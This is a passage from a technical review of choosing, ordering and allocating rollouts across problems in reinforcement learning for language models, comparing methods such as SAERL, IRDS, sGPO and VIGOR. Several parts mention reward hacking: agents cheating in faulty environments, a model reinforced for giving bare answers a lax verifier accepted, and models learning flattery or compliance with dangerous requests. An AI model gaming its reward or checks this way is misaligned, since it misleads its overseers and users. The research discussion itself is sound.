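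The rule has some weaknesses. Because it ignores signs, a problem that pushed the first two features down by 2 and 3 would look identical to B, even though it would teach the opposite of A. Starting with the strongest gradients may also favour short solutions, since gradients averaged over tokens tend to be smaller for long responses. SAERL also keeps any problem that goes unsolved because its grader rejects correct answers, so a team should look for faulty graders first.

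### Ordering and batching

For the other two decisions, Jing and colleagues grouped the problems into ten clusters by their activation representations. The clusters only loosely follow the dataset's topic labels. One consists mostly of problems about limits, while another mixes short, easy algebra problems from many topics.

The researchers then trained a linear model on 3,000 problems with difficulty labels, used it to predict the difficulty of the rest, and corrected the predictions for each cluster. They ordered the problems in each cluster from easy to hard, cut each sequence into batches of 128, and alternated between clusters, so that training covered all ten while the overall difficulty rose.

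Finally, the researchers swap the last eight problems in each batch with problems from a batch in another cluster of similar difficulty and length. They tried five amounts of mixing, from none to 32 problems, and eight worked best. They attribute this to a trade-off, which can be illustrated with a single weight. Suppose the ideal update to the weight is 2, and one cluster's problems produce an average update of 1 while another's produce an average of 9. Replacing eight of the first cluster's 128 problems moves the batch average from 1 to 1.5, which is closer to the ideal. Replacing 32 moves it to 3, which is no better than not mixing at all. This explains why a little mixing could improve a single-cluster batch, but not why single-cluster batches should beat ordinary shuffled ones, whose average is already right.

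### Results

After 900 steps of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 52.6% on six mathematics benchmarks with SAERL and 49.5% with plain GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 61.9% with SAERL and 60.0% with GRPO. SAERL used 43% of the problems, but this didn't by itself save computation, because both runs had the same number of steps and rollouts. SAERL went through its smaller set about 2.6 times.

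SAERL also learned faster. The small model took an average of 310 steps to reach a target accuracy with SAERL and 537 with plain GRPO, a reduction of 42%. The larger model took 223 steps with SAERL and 313 with plain GRPO. The target on each benchmark was the lowest final score of any method in the comparison, so it is a low target that can change when the list of methods changes. Plain GRPO takes 537 steps in the main comparison, 600 in the ablations and 657 in some later tests, even though its final scores are the same in all of them.

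The average also mixes two kinds of score. An AIME 2024 problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, while the other five benchmarks use average accuracy. Two extra AIME problems account for 1.1 of the 3.1 points gained by the small model. When the researchers used average accuracy for all six benchmarks, the gain was 2.2 points. Their learning curves for the small model show three runs per method, but the main comparison seems to use single runs, because every AIME score in it is a whole number of problems out of 30.

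For the small model, SAERL's strongest competitor was sorting the problems by the dataset's own difficulty labels, which reached 50.6% and took 463 steps. For the larger model, it was GAINRL, a method based on the angles between activations, which reached 61.4% and took 250 steps. SAERL's lead over these methods, which were stronger than plain GRPO, was 2.0 points for the small model and only 0.5 for the larger one.

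### Which parts helped

Jing and colleagues also tested the parts of SAERL separately on the small model:

| Training data | Average accuracy | Steps to target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 49.5% | 600 |
| Selection only | 52.4% | 427 |
| Ordering only | 50.9% | 610 |
| Batching only | 49.8% | 590 |
| Ordering and batching | 52.5% | 437 |
| Everything | 52.6% | 333 |

Selection alone gave nearly the full gain in accuracy, and so did ordering combined with batching. Using all three mainly reduced the number of training steps. Ordering alone did about as well as sorting by the true difficulty labels, which is useful when a team has only 3,000 labels.

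The SAE seems to have helped beyond providing access to the model's internals. When the researchers used ordinary activations and their gradients instead of SAE features, selection scored 50.8%, and ordering and batching together scored 50.3%. The choice of SAE matters too. Ordering and batching with an SAE from Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.4%, slightly less than sorting by difficulty labels.

The ablations don't include a simple baseline that drops the problems the model always solves and takes a random sample of the rest. This baseline would need no extra attempts, because the eight per problem already give a rough pass rate. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the gain from selection comes from the similarity test.

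### What the plan costs

SAERL needs eight attempts at each of the 103,022 problems, or 824,176 rollouts, and a gradient calculation for each one. For the small model, it then saves 227 steps of 128 problems with eight rollouts each, or 232,448 rollouts. By this count, selection uses 3.5 times as many rollouts as it saves.

| Item | Rollouts | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, including gradients | 824,176 | 32.6 |
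| Finding the active features in every problem | 0 | about 1 |
| Training the two SAEs | 0 | 468 |
| Saved in the 1.5-billion-parameter run | 232,448 | Not reported |
| Saved in the 7-billion-parameter run | 92,160 | Not reported |

SAERL compares better on time, because generating rollouts in bulk is more efficient than generating them during training, when no step can finish until its slowest rollout does. The 227 steps it saves would make up for the 32.6 GPU-hours used for selection if each step took at least 65 seconds on eight GPUs. In *IRDS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of similar size with the same number of problems and rollouts per step, and each step took about two minutes on eight GPUs of another type. At that speed, SAERL would save about 62 GPU-hours of training, nearly twice the time used for selection.

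Jing and colleagues report that SAERL uses less compute than two gradient-based methods, which took 61.7 and 277.4 GPU-hours, but their comparison leaves out training the SAEs. The SAE used for selection took 352 GPU-hours to train, so including it would make SAERL the most compute-intensive of the three. It would take about eight runs of the small model to save as much compute as training both SAEs used. A team can avoid this training if it can download a suitable SAE, and public ones for Qwen models have appeared since the project began.

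Reusing the plan on larger models makes selection more worthwhile, because the plan is already made and each avoided step saves more compute. The 7-billion-parameter run saved 90 steps. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) needed 9.6 hours on eight H100 GPUs to train a model of that size for 200 steps. At that rate, 90 steps take about 35 GPU-hours, so a single run would save roughly as much compute as selection used, if the team already had the SAEs. Compared with GAINRL, however, SAERL saved only 27 steps, and it would take about three such runs to save that much compute.

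For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, even a small saving in steps would far exceed this overhead, but nobody has tested whether the plan would still help at that size. It reduced steps by 42% at 1.5 billion parameters and by 29% at 7 billion. The small model's attempts also become a poorer guide as the size gap grows, since a much larger model may always solve a problem that the small one solves three times in eight.

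### Covering different kinds of problem

IRDS, the method that Li and colleagues developed, also selects problems with SAE features, but it makes more use of pass rates. It groups the features into 256 clusters and describes each problem by how active each cluster is. Eight attempts per problem then provide two weights. One is highest for problems that the model never solves. The other, called trainability, is highest for problems it solves half the time:

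trainability = (s + 1)(9 − s)/110

Here s is the number of successes out of eight. The weight is 0.23 for four successes and 0.08 for zero or eight. IRDS uses the weights to favour the kinds of problem that the model often fails and, within those kinds, the problems that it sometimes solves.

IRDS then picks problems one at a time, and each pick lowers the value of similar problems. In a simplified version with two clusters, a first problem described by (2, 0) has a value of log(1 + 4) = 1.61. After IRDS picks it, an identical problem has a value of only log(1 + 4/5) = 0.59, while a problem described by (0, 1.5) still has a value of log(1 + 2.25) = 1.18. IRDS would therefore pick the different problem next, even though its initial value was lower than the duplicate's. IRDS could still pick the duplicate later, whereas SAERL would discard it.

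Trained on 20% of a set of 40,309 problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 67.0% when IRDS selected the problems, 63.1% with the best competing method and 56.2% with random selection. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 22.6%, 22.1% and 22.1%. Each result comes from one run, and nearly three-quarters of the test questions come from one benchmark, OlympiadBench.

Selecting problems for Qwen3-4B took 56 GPU-hours, almost as much as the 66 GPU-hours of training that followed. A team could instead spend that time training on more problems. Training on a random 30% of the data would have taken less total time than using IRDS to select and train on 20%. Qwen3-4B scored 58.0% with the random 30%, far below its score with IRDS. But IRDS gained almost nothing on Llama, which scored 22.4% with the random 30%.

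In an ablation without the trainability weight, which uses pass rates, IRDS chose so many unsolvable problems that Qwen3-4B scored 47.9%, well below its score with random selection. Replacing the SAE clusters with compressed gradients lowered the score by 4.5 points on that model and by 1.1 to 2.1 points on the other two.

Unlike a pass rate, the clusters also show what kinds of problem the method favours. For Qwen3-4B, the top cluster was multiple-choice questions with five lettered options. In one example, the digits of a number add up to 1,274, and the model has to choose a possible digit sum for the next number. The model failed all eight attempts, although the solution takes only a few lines of arithmetic. It may be weak at such questions, but the grader may also accept only a letter where the model gives a number, or the response may have run past its length limit. A team that noticed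 this cluster could check the cause before training on it.

### Ordering problems by angles between activations

GAINRL, the method in *Angles Don't Lie* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025), uses neither SAEs nor trial rollouts. It is based on the fact that the size of a weight update depends partly on the angles between the activations of different tokens. If two tokens have activations of length 1 and the loss pushes their outputs the same way, the squared size of the update is 4 when the activations point in the same direction, but only 2 when they are at right angles. Tokens whose activations point in similar directions should therefore produce larger updates, other things being equal.

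The researchers score each problem by adding two average cosine similarities, one among the final-layer activations of the question's tokens and one between those activations and the activations of the instructions that come before the question. This takes one pass over the text. A model with half a billion parameters scored about 7,000 problems in less than ten minutes on one GPU.

Training starts with the highest-scoring problems and moves down the list at a speed that depends on how well the model is doing. With the published settings and an average score of 0.4, the centre of the sampling range would move about 296 places down the list if the model solved 70% of its current problems, and about 93 places back up if it solved 30%.

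On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GAINRL matched plain GRPO's 200-round result after 80 rounds of training. However, the score does not measure what a problem teaches. It also leaves out whether the tokens' outputs need to move in the same direction, which affects the size of the update just as much. In tests by Jing and colleagues, GAINRL was slower than plain GRPO on the small model but second only to SAERL on the larger one.

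### Matching gradients without an SAE

Other methods compare gradients directly. If a training step on problem A would also improve performance on problem B, the two problems' gradients point in similar directions. A team can therefore look for training problems whose gradients match those of a small validation set.

CROPI, developed by Zhu and colleagues, does this repeatedly. It saves rollouts from the starting model, uses them to recalculate the gradients as the policy changes, and trains on the best-matching 10% of problems in each phase. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the accuracy of full-data training in 2.66 times fewer steps. Training was about 2.16 times faster, counting the time for selection but not for the initial rollouts. The validation problems came from the same test sets used for the main result, which could favour CROPI, but accuracy also rose on other tests.

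Because CROPI relies on old rollouts, it can't estimate a gradient for a problem that the starting model always failed, even after the policy has learned to solve it. SAERL keeps such problems for this reason. CROPI also tended to choose problems that had become easy. In one analysis, the current policy solved 87% of the top-ranked problems by step 800, far above the usual recommendation of half.

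*LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares each problem with the rest of the training set instead of a validation set, and gives more weight to problems the model solves about half the time. Training on 1,000 selected problems gave a score of 77.5% on GSM8K, compared with 77.0% for training on the full set. Training on 1,000 of 17,000 harder problems gave an average of 42.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for training on all 17,000. LearnAlign tends to select problems that resemble many others, while SAERL drops those that closely resemble a stronger one. LearnAlign's approach makes more sense for a very small selection, which has to be typical of the whole set, and SAERL's for a large one, where near-duplicates add up.

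*GradAlign* (2026) also matches training problems to a validation set. This increases a run's compute by about 65%, so the method would save compute overall only if it reached the same accuracy in less than 61% of the usual steps. According to the paper, an unrepresentative validation set would also steer training towards the wrong problems.

Jing and colleagues compared most of these methods under the same conditions:

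| Method | 1.5B model: accuracy | Steps to target | 7B model: accuracy | Steps to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 49.5% | 537 | 60.0% | 313 |
| Difficulty labels | 50.6% | 463 | 60.7% | 430 |
| Measured pass rates | 50.1% | 523 | 60.3% | 323 |
| LearnAlign | 49.9% | 517 | 61.0% | 363 |
| CROPI | 50.0% | 590 | 60.5% | 510 |
| IRDS | 50.1% | 500 | – | – |
| GAINRL | 49.5% | 640 | 61.4% | 250 |
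| SAERL | 52.6% | 310 | 61.9% | 223 |

Apart from SAERL, the methods gained at most 1.4 points over plain GRPO, and several slowed training. A competitor implemented these methods and ran them on a dataset for which nobody had tuned them, so each can probably do better than the table shows. Still, large gains in a method's own paper may not carry over to another team's data. Using measured pass rates looks especially inefficient here, because the researchers made 128 attempts per problem. That came to about 13 million rollouts, 14 times as many as in the training run.

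### Testing a feature before selecting data with it

Unlike these methods, interpretability-guided data selection (IGDS), a framework from April 2026, checks whether the features it uses affect the model's performance, although only for supervised fine-tuning. In *From Insight to Action*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) first look for SAE features that are active on most examples of a task. They amplify each feature while the model does the task and measure whether its answers improve. They then rank the training examples by how strongly each activates the most helpful feature, and fine-tune on the top half.

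On mathematics, Gemma-2-2B solved 37.8% of 500 test problems within eight attempts after training on the half of the data that IGDS selected, 32.2% after training on all of it, and 29.2% after training on a random half. The paper describes the gain over the full data as a 17.4% improvement, which is a relative figure and corresponds to 28 more problems. The other eight combinations of model and task gained between 0.2% and 3.4% over the full data. Without the amplification test, Gemma-2-2B's mathematics score fell to 33.0%.

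A feature that improves answers doesn't necessarily represent the skill its name suggests. When the researchers amplified the best mathematics feature, the model used words such as "answer" and "final" more often. The feature may therefore help the model finish and present its answer, like the formatting features that Du and colleagues found. IGDS would need changes before it could guide reinforcement learning, because the problems that activate a useful feature most strongly could be ones the model always solves, which would produce only zero-variance groups.

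### Beyond mathematics

The evidence for using SAE features to plan reinforcement learning comes almost entirely from mathematics. Jing and colleagues trained and tested models with SAERL only on mathematics. Li and colleagues trained models with IRDS on mathematics, then tested them on programming and reading comprehension. Qwen3-4B averaged 64.9% on those tests when trained with IRDS and 65.9% when trained on randomly chosen problems. IGDS worked on summarization and translation, but with supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

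GAINRL has the most direct evidence from another field. Wang and colleagues used it to train a model on programming problems, and after 110 rounds it matched the performance that plain GRPO reached after 200. The problems were self-contained, unlike long tasks in which an agent explores a software project.

Long agent tasks would be harder to choose and order this way. Eight trial rollouts are practical when each is a page or two of algebra, but much less so when each takes an hour and a half. An average over hundreds of commands could also hide the few that determined the outcome, so two tasks might look alike because both involve a lot of file searching. Cheating in a faulty environment also produces a strong gradient, which SAERL would treat as a useful training signal, so it might keep the faulty task and drop a similar task without the fault.

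## Dividing compute between easy and hard problems

A team that has chosen its problems still has to decide how many rollouts to spend on each. Standard GRPO gives them all the same number, often eight, although a group teaches the policy something only if it contains both successes and failures. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is mixed with probability

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

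The subtracted terms are the chances that every rollout succeeds and that every rollout fails.

| Success rate | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts | Average rollouts per mixed group, in groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 24 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 104 |

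Getting a mixed group therefore takes about 13 times as much compute at a 1% success rate as at 50%. The formula is symmetrical, so sampling wastes as many groups on a problem the policy solves 95% of the time as on one it solves 5% of the time.

When a hard problem does produce a mixed group, the signal is as strong as in any other mixed group by one common measure, the sum of squared advantages. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) shows that this sum is the same however many rollouts in the mixed group succeed. In a group of eight, one success gives 2.65² + 7 × 0.38², or about 8, and four successes give 8 × 1.00², also 8.

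Moving rollouts from easier to harder problems can help surprisingly little. Suppose a team has 16 rollouts for two problems, one with a success rate of 50% and one with 5%. Giving each problem eight rollouts produces an average of 0.99 + 0.34 = 1.33 mixed groups, meaning groups with both successes and failures. The best split, six for the easier problem and ten for the harder one, raises the average to 0.97 + 0.40 = 1.37. Keeping the even split but replacing the harder problem with another that the policy solves half the time raises it to 1.98, a much larger gain.

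This calculation treats every mixed group as equally useful, but a rare success on a hard problem could teach the policy something important, or it could be a fluke.

### Training on one level of difficulty

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, published in May 2026, tests this directly. The researchers let each starting model attempt every problem in the MATH training set eight times, sorted the problems by the results, and ran GRPO on each band with an equal rollout budget. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

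| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.91 | 36.13 | 21.30 |
| All | 37.63 | 46.68 | 20.81 |
| Easy (solved 8 times) | 33.57 | 42.99 | 20.80 |
| Medium (solved at least once) | 38.08 | 47.64 | 21.29 |
| Hard (never solved) | 31.88 | 35.45 | 19.74 |

Training on hard problems alone barely helped the smallest model and made the other two slightly worse. The advantage of medium problems over the full dataset is much less certain. It is under one point for every model, and solving one more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 adds 0.67 points to the average. The paper also defines "medium" in two ways, one of which includes problems that the model always solves, so the result supports dropping hard problems more than it supports dropping easy ones.

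The researchers then trained 30 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on a single problem repeated throughout the run. The starting model scored 64.0% on MATH-500.

| Band | Success rate on the problem at the start | Lowest and highest MATH-500 score | Average MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy problems | 70–88% | 65.0–68.6% | 66.3% |
| 10 medium problems | 59–81% | 64.6–72.0% | 67.3% |
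| 10 hard problems | 0–43% | 48.0–71.4% | 63.5% |

Eight attempts evidently give only a rough measure of difficulty, since the easy and medium bands overlap. The most helpful "hard" problem had a recorded success rate of 43% at the start, so it was probably a medium problem with an unlucky sample. Three of the hard problems never earned any reward and changed the model very little. Of the seven that did earn reward, four raised the MATH-500 score and three lowered it. The danger therefore comes from hard problems that start earning reward, and whether they help or harm the model depends on which kind of success GRPO finds first.

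One harmful case was a geometry problem for which the model wrote only the answer, 40. The verifier accepted it, and GRPO reinforced answering without working. Over 58 steps, the average response length on other problems fell from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 steps, before accuracy dropped, so a team could have noticed the trouble by tracking response length alone.

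Other problems were hard because their reference answers were wrong. In one, a man takes nine pills a day for 14 days, and the question asks for the total cost. The correct total is $574, but the dataset's answer is 41, the cost of a single day. The model gave the right answer but received no reward. A team should check the reference answers of unsolved problems before running more rollouts on them.

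### What each band changed inside the model

The researchers used a temporal SAE to see what the models learned from each band. Unlike an ordinary SAE, which treats each token separately, a temporal SAE reserves some of its features for content that lasts over several tokens, such as the subject of a passage. Its training objective pushes those features to take similar values on neighbouring tokens. The researchers trained one with 24,576 features on layer 16 of the model trained on the full dataset, then froze it and applied it to the models trained on each band.

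They ranked features by a reasoning score, which is a feature's share of all feature activity on a fixed list of words associated with reasoning, minus its share on other words. A feature that supplies 0.4% of the activity on the listed words and 0.1% on other words scores 0.3 percentage points, or less if it responds to only a few kinds of reasoning word.

Training on easy problems strengthened features for direct calculation and short answers, while training on medium problems strengthened features for drawing conclusions, checking a proof and narrating a derivation. Training on hard problems suppressed more reasoning features than training on easy or medium ones, and many of the features it strengthened respond to surface details, such as subscripts in formulas or the letters that name points in a diagram.

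Yet hard problems also produced 35 features that appeared in no other difficulty band, compared with five for easy problems and four for medium ones. The researchers describe hard problems as "mechanistically rich", even though training on them gave the worst results in the study.

The counting method probably explains much of the puzzle. A feature is unique to a band if its reasoning score rises sharply there and stays flat, falls or rises much less in the other two. Easy and medium problems had similar success rates and similar effects, so a feature that both bands strengthened would count for neither. Training on hard problems had more distinct effects, so its changes were more likely to count as unique. The count of 35 therefore measures how unusual the changes were. It is little evidence of whether they were useful, particularly as the score depends on which words a feature accompanies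 and not on whether the reasoning is sound.

The same caution applies to the paper's claim that reinforcement learning builds new reasoning behaviours. The claim rests on 13 features whose scores started near zero and rose during the run on the full dataset. A score near zero can mean that a feature is inactive, or that it is equally active on reasoning words and other words. One of the four features the researchers describe responds to the phrase that introduces a boxed final answer. That looks more like the formatting that Du and colleagues saw reinforcement learning amplify than a new reasoning behaviour.

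### Two ways to rescue hard problems

The first remedy is to rewrite each hard problem backwards. For example, "How far does a train travel in three hours at 60 km/h?" becomes "A train travels 180 km in three hours. What is its speed?" The researchers do this for every number in a question, in two different wordings, so a problem with three numbers yields up to six new problems. They aim to turn a problem the model never solves into related ones it sometimes solves.

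The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.86% after training on the rewritten problems, about five points more than after training on the originals. This is useful for a team with many unsolved problems, and the method needs no SAE. But the rewritten set also contains more problems, and the researchers do not report the effect of rewriting medium problems in the same way.

The second remedy, Reasoning Feature-Guided Optimization (RFGO), uses the temporal SAE during training. It has two parts:

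1. In a mixed group, RFGO adjusts the size of the update for each token. It measures how far the reasoning features in each sentence have moved from their values in the reference model, and gives more weight to tokens that come before or within sentences with large movements. The weights stay between 0.8 and 1.2, so a token with an advantage of +1.00 counts as something between +0.80 and +1.20. The verifier still decides whether its probability goes up or down.
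2. In a zero-variance group, RFGO replaces the verifier's reward with a proxy, the weighted average activity of the reasoning features in each rollout. GRPO can then rank the rollouts even though all of them failed or all of them succeeded.

The proxy is the riskier part because GRPO can turn a tiny difference in feature activity into a full-sized update towards a wrong answer. Suppose four failed rollouts score 0.30, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.32. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, the same as if the scores were ten times further apart.

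The paper compares RFGO's average score of 38.40% with 36.67% for the full dataset and 30.91% for hard problems. Most of the 1.73-point lead over the full dataset comes from AIME 2024, where the model solved five problems instead of three, adding 1.33 points to the average. The rest comes from a gain on AMC, another competition, while scores on the other three benchmarks fell slightly.

The baselines also need correcting. The 30.91% figure for hard problems matches the untrained model's score on every benchmark, and the paper's detailed results list 31.88% for hard problems and 37.63% for the full dataset. More importantly, they list 38.08% for training on medium problems, which requires only eight attempts per problem and no SAE. RFGO beats that simple filter by 0.32 points, or less than half an AIME problem. As tested, RFGO also needs a finished training run first, because the researchers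 trained its SAE on the last checkpoint of the ordinary run.

### Measuring success rates in advance

Several methods divide the compute without looking inside the model. *sGPO* (Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures success rates once, before training, with eight attempts per problem. It drops problems that the model solves at least seven times and keeps only a tenth of those the model never solves. Each remaining problem gets a group of two, four or eight rollouts, roughly the inverse of its success rate, so that each group contains about one success. Training runs from the easiest groups to the hardest.

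Sudalairaj and colleagues choose group sizes that aim for one success, because a lone success gets the largest advantage that a group of that size can give. This reasoning is open to question, since the total signal in a mixed group does not depend on the number of successes, as the earlier sum shows, and small groups often come out uniform. At a success rate of 50%, a group of two is mixed only half the time. Small groups do offer more variety. At that success rate, 1,000 rollouts yield about 250 mixed groups if split into pairs and 124 if split into groups of eight, although each mixed pair carries only a quarter of the signal of a mixed group of eight.

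sGPO still uses much less computation than DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards zero-variance groups and generates more until its batch is full. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO used 22.3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and sGPO used 8.9 × 10¹⁸, including 1.6 × 10¹⁸ for the initial attempts. Accuracy over five competition benchmarks averaged 13.8% with sGPO and 12.9% with DAPO. (The paper prints averages two points higher, which do not match its benchmark scores.) On science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model reached the same accuracy with 2.7 times less computation. The saving in time may be smaller, since rollouts use GPUs inefficiently.

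Most of this saving comes from dropping problems, as the two-problem example would suggest. Sudalairaj and colleagues attribute 69% of the saving in training to dropping problems and the rest to smaller groups, though their ablation implies that dropping problems accounts for about 88%. Keeping some unsolved problems also seems worthwhile. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 28.3% when they kept none, 31.0% when they kept a tenth and 29.8% when they kept a quarter, but differences this small on 30 problems are weak evidence.

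After one pass through the data, the share of problems that the model solved nearly every time had risen from 9% to 34%, so the original group sizes were badly out of date. Yet when the researchers measured again and reassigned the problems, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to about 25% in the second pass, whereas keeping the old assignments raised it to about 32%. The researchers think that their assignment rule, applied to the new measurements, concentrated training on problems that were too hard.

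A team can also use a smaller model to make its first estimates of success rates. Sha and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model attempt 250 problems 16 times each, then used the results to choose problems for a 7-billion-parameter model, updating the estimates as training went on. Their rule for choosing problems accounts for uncertainty in these estimates. If the policy is known to solve a problem half the time, the probability that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures is 0.99. If nothing is known about the problem, so that every success rate is equally likely, the average probability is only 0.78, and the rule ranks this problem below the first.

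This cut zero-variance groups in the first ten steps by 55% compared with the same rule starting from no information, with no clear change in final accuracy over 16 runs of each. Combined with DAPO, it reduced the rollouts in a run from 8,256 to 7,381 at the same MATH-500 accuracy. The 875 rollouts saved are far fewer than the 4,000 responses generated by the smaller model. But if the compute per response is proportional to model size, about two runs would save as much compute as those responses used.

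### Adjusting the split during training

Other methods adjust the number of rollouts per problem as the rewards come in. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) propose VIGOR, which starts every problem in a batch with two rollouts. It then repeatedly keeps the half of the problems with the most varied rewards, giving each remaining problem four more rollouts the first time, eight the second and 16 the third. In a batch of 64 problems, 32 end up with two rollouts, 16 with six, eight with 14 and eight with 30. The total is 512 rollouts, the same as giving every problem eight.

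*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaRoll-GRPO, which does nearly the opposite. The method tries to make outcomes as varied as possible on the problem in each batch where they vary least, so once a problem has produced both a success and a failure, the remaining rollouts tend to go to problems that have not. Before training, the researchers compute the best next choice for every possible pattern of successes and failures and store the results in a table. The number of patterns grows very quickly with the number of problems, so the method can only divide rollouts among a few problems at a time.

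The two methods treat hard problems very differently. At a success rate of 5%, two rollouts have less than a 10% chance of including both a success and a failure, so VIGOR will usually abandon the problem for that step. AdaRoll-GRPO would keep trying. Both report gains over equal division at the same number of rollouts:

| Method | Model and task | Equal division | Adaptive division |
|---|---|---|---|
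| VIGOR | Qwen2.5-3B, six mathematics benchmarks | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| VIGOR | Qwen2.5-7B, six mathematics benchmarks | 49.8% | 51.0% |
| VIGOR | Qwen3-8B, programming problems fully solved | 44.0% | 45.7% |
| AdaRoll-GRPO | Llama 3.1-8B, MATH | 42.6% | 48.6% |
| AdaRoll-GRPO | Gemma 3-4B, commonsense questions | 66.5% | 77.7% |
| AdaRoll-GRPO | Qwen 2-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 77.8% | 77.9% |

VIGOR's main benefit is speed. It reached a target accuracy on Qwen2.5-3B with 2.3 times fewer rollouts, and matched GRPO's final programming score with 1.49 times fewer, without adding time per step. In an ablation, it also beat choosing problems by difficulty or at random. AdaRoll-GRPO's gains are larger, but the evidence for them is weaker. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues chose its objective from six candidates by comparing scores on the test sets, and the commonsense scores are consistent with a test of only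 170 questions. The gains tended to be larger on datasets with a wider spread of difficulty, as expected if the method works as intended. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same data, so it is unclear whether it helps to persist with hard problems.

Every method of this kind depends on knowing the current success rate. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* that a fair coin lands the same way four times in a row 12.5% of the time, so a few rollouts can easily give a misleading estimate. They use a separate text model to link similar problems, so that a rollout on one problem also updates the estimates for those linked to it. They report better performance with the same number of rollouts.

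For agents, a team can also divide compute within a single attempt. TRACE, a method from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses a learned predictor to estimate the chance of success after each turn. It chooses the number of rollouts per task with the mixed-group formula, then branches from the turns where the outcome still seems uncertain. If an agent has a 50% chance of success after its sixth search, new continuations from there will probably include both successes and failures, without repeating the first six searches. Everything before the branch is identical, so the team can also tell more precisely where attempts go wrong. On questions that require several searches, TRACE raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 2.8 points over competing methods with the same amount of sampling.

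### More rollouts on easy problems can narrow what a model solves

The methods so far mostly aim for higher accuracy on single attempts. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, also measured pass@256. They classed MATH problems as easy if Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved them in 9 to 11 of 12 attempts, medium if it solved them in 5 to 8, and hard if it solved them in 1 to 4. They then trained the model separately on 1,400 problems from each band, using group sizes of 4, 8 and 16, for nine runs in all.

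Larger groups raised average accuracy slightly in every difficulty band, but they lowered pass@256 on easy problems and raised it on hard ones. On medium problems, pass@256 was highest with groups of eight. Yu and colleagues suggest that extra rollouts on easy problems make the model rely on a few familiar solution patterns, so it becomes nearly certain to solve some test problems and fails completely on others.

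The experiment does not isolate the effect of group size. Each update used 256 rollouts, so runs with groups of 16 covered 16 problems per update and needed four times as many updates to get through the data as runs with groups of four. They also took more than three times as long (16.4 hours instead of 5.0 for the easy problems). The drop in pass@256 may come from training longer on easy problems, which would fit what Chen and colleagues found about overtraining. Either way, the extra compute improved accuracy only marginally and left the model able to solve fewer problems within 256 attempts. "Hard" here also means a success rate of roughly 8% to 33%, so the result does not support using more compute on problems that the model almost never solves.

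Yu and colleagues used this finding to build a method that generates more branches for a problem when the first attempts fail, and rewards successful branches that differ from one another. Compared with GRPO at a similar number of generated tokens, the method raised average pass@k from 48.2% to 54.9% on a 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.3% to 60.4% on a 4-billion-parameter model.

### Which signal to use

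For short, self-contained problems, the best-supported first step is to measure pass rates with about eight attempts each, drop the problems the model nearly always solves, and keep a small sample of those it never solves. This step produced most of the savings in sGPO. If a smaller model's results on the same problems already exist, they can replace part of the measurement. During the run, the rewards provide a current signal that requires no extra measurement, and VIGOR shows that a team can act on it within a single step. For long agent tasks, where eight trial attempts may take too much compute, branching from uncertain turns looks more promising but has less evidence behind it.

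Problems of medium difficulty provide the most signal per rollout for a model that will give single answers. If a system will test many of the model's attempts at each problem, the team should shift rollouts towards problems the model solves occasionally, and track pass@256 when deciding whether to end the run.

No study has yet shown that internal signals divide rollouts among problems better than pass rates do. In the closest test, RFGO scored 38.40% and the medium-difficulty filter scored 38.08%, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. SAERL beat measured pass rates at choosing which problems to train on, and it could predict the difficulty of unlabeled problems from activations, but it gave every problem the same number of rollouts.

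Internal signals could help more with problems that the model never solves. These problems all have a pass rate of zero, so pass rates cannot distinguish a problem that is nearly within reach from one that is hopeless or has a wrong reference answer. To test whether activations can distinguish them, a team could use activations to score the unsolved problems before a run, then check which ones the model has learned to solve by the end.

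## Changing what the training signal rewards

Choosing problems and dividing compute determine how much a model learns from each problem. They don't help when the reward itself favours something unwanted, as Dolci's preference pairs do when they reward compliance with dangerous requests. Bhalla and colleagues compare four ways to keep a model from learning such a trait while it learns from the rest of the data:

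- **Data filtering** removes the examples, or the individual tokens, in which the trait appears.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction during training that asks for the trait, such as "flatter the user". The team leaves the instruction out when people use the model.
- **Activation steering** adds the trait's direction to the model's activations during training and stops afterwards.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the trait from the reward.

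### Why each method removes the incentive

The reward formula shows why asking for an unwanted trait can reduce it rather than teach it. In the earlier flattery example, with β at 0.5, one extra point of reward for flattery raises its log-odds by 2 and its share of responses from 10% to 45%.

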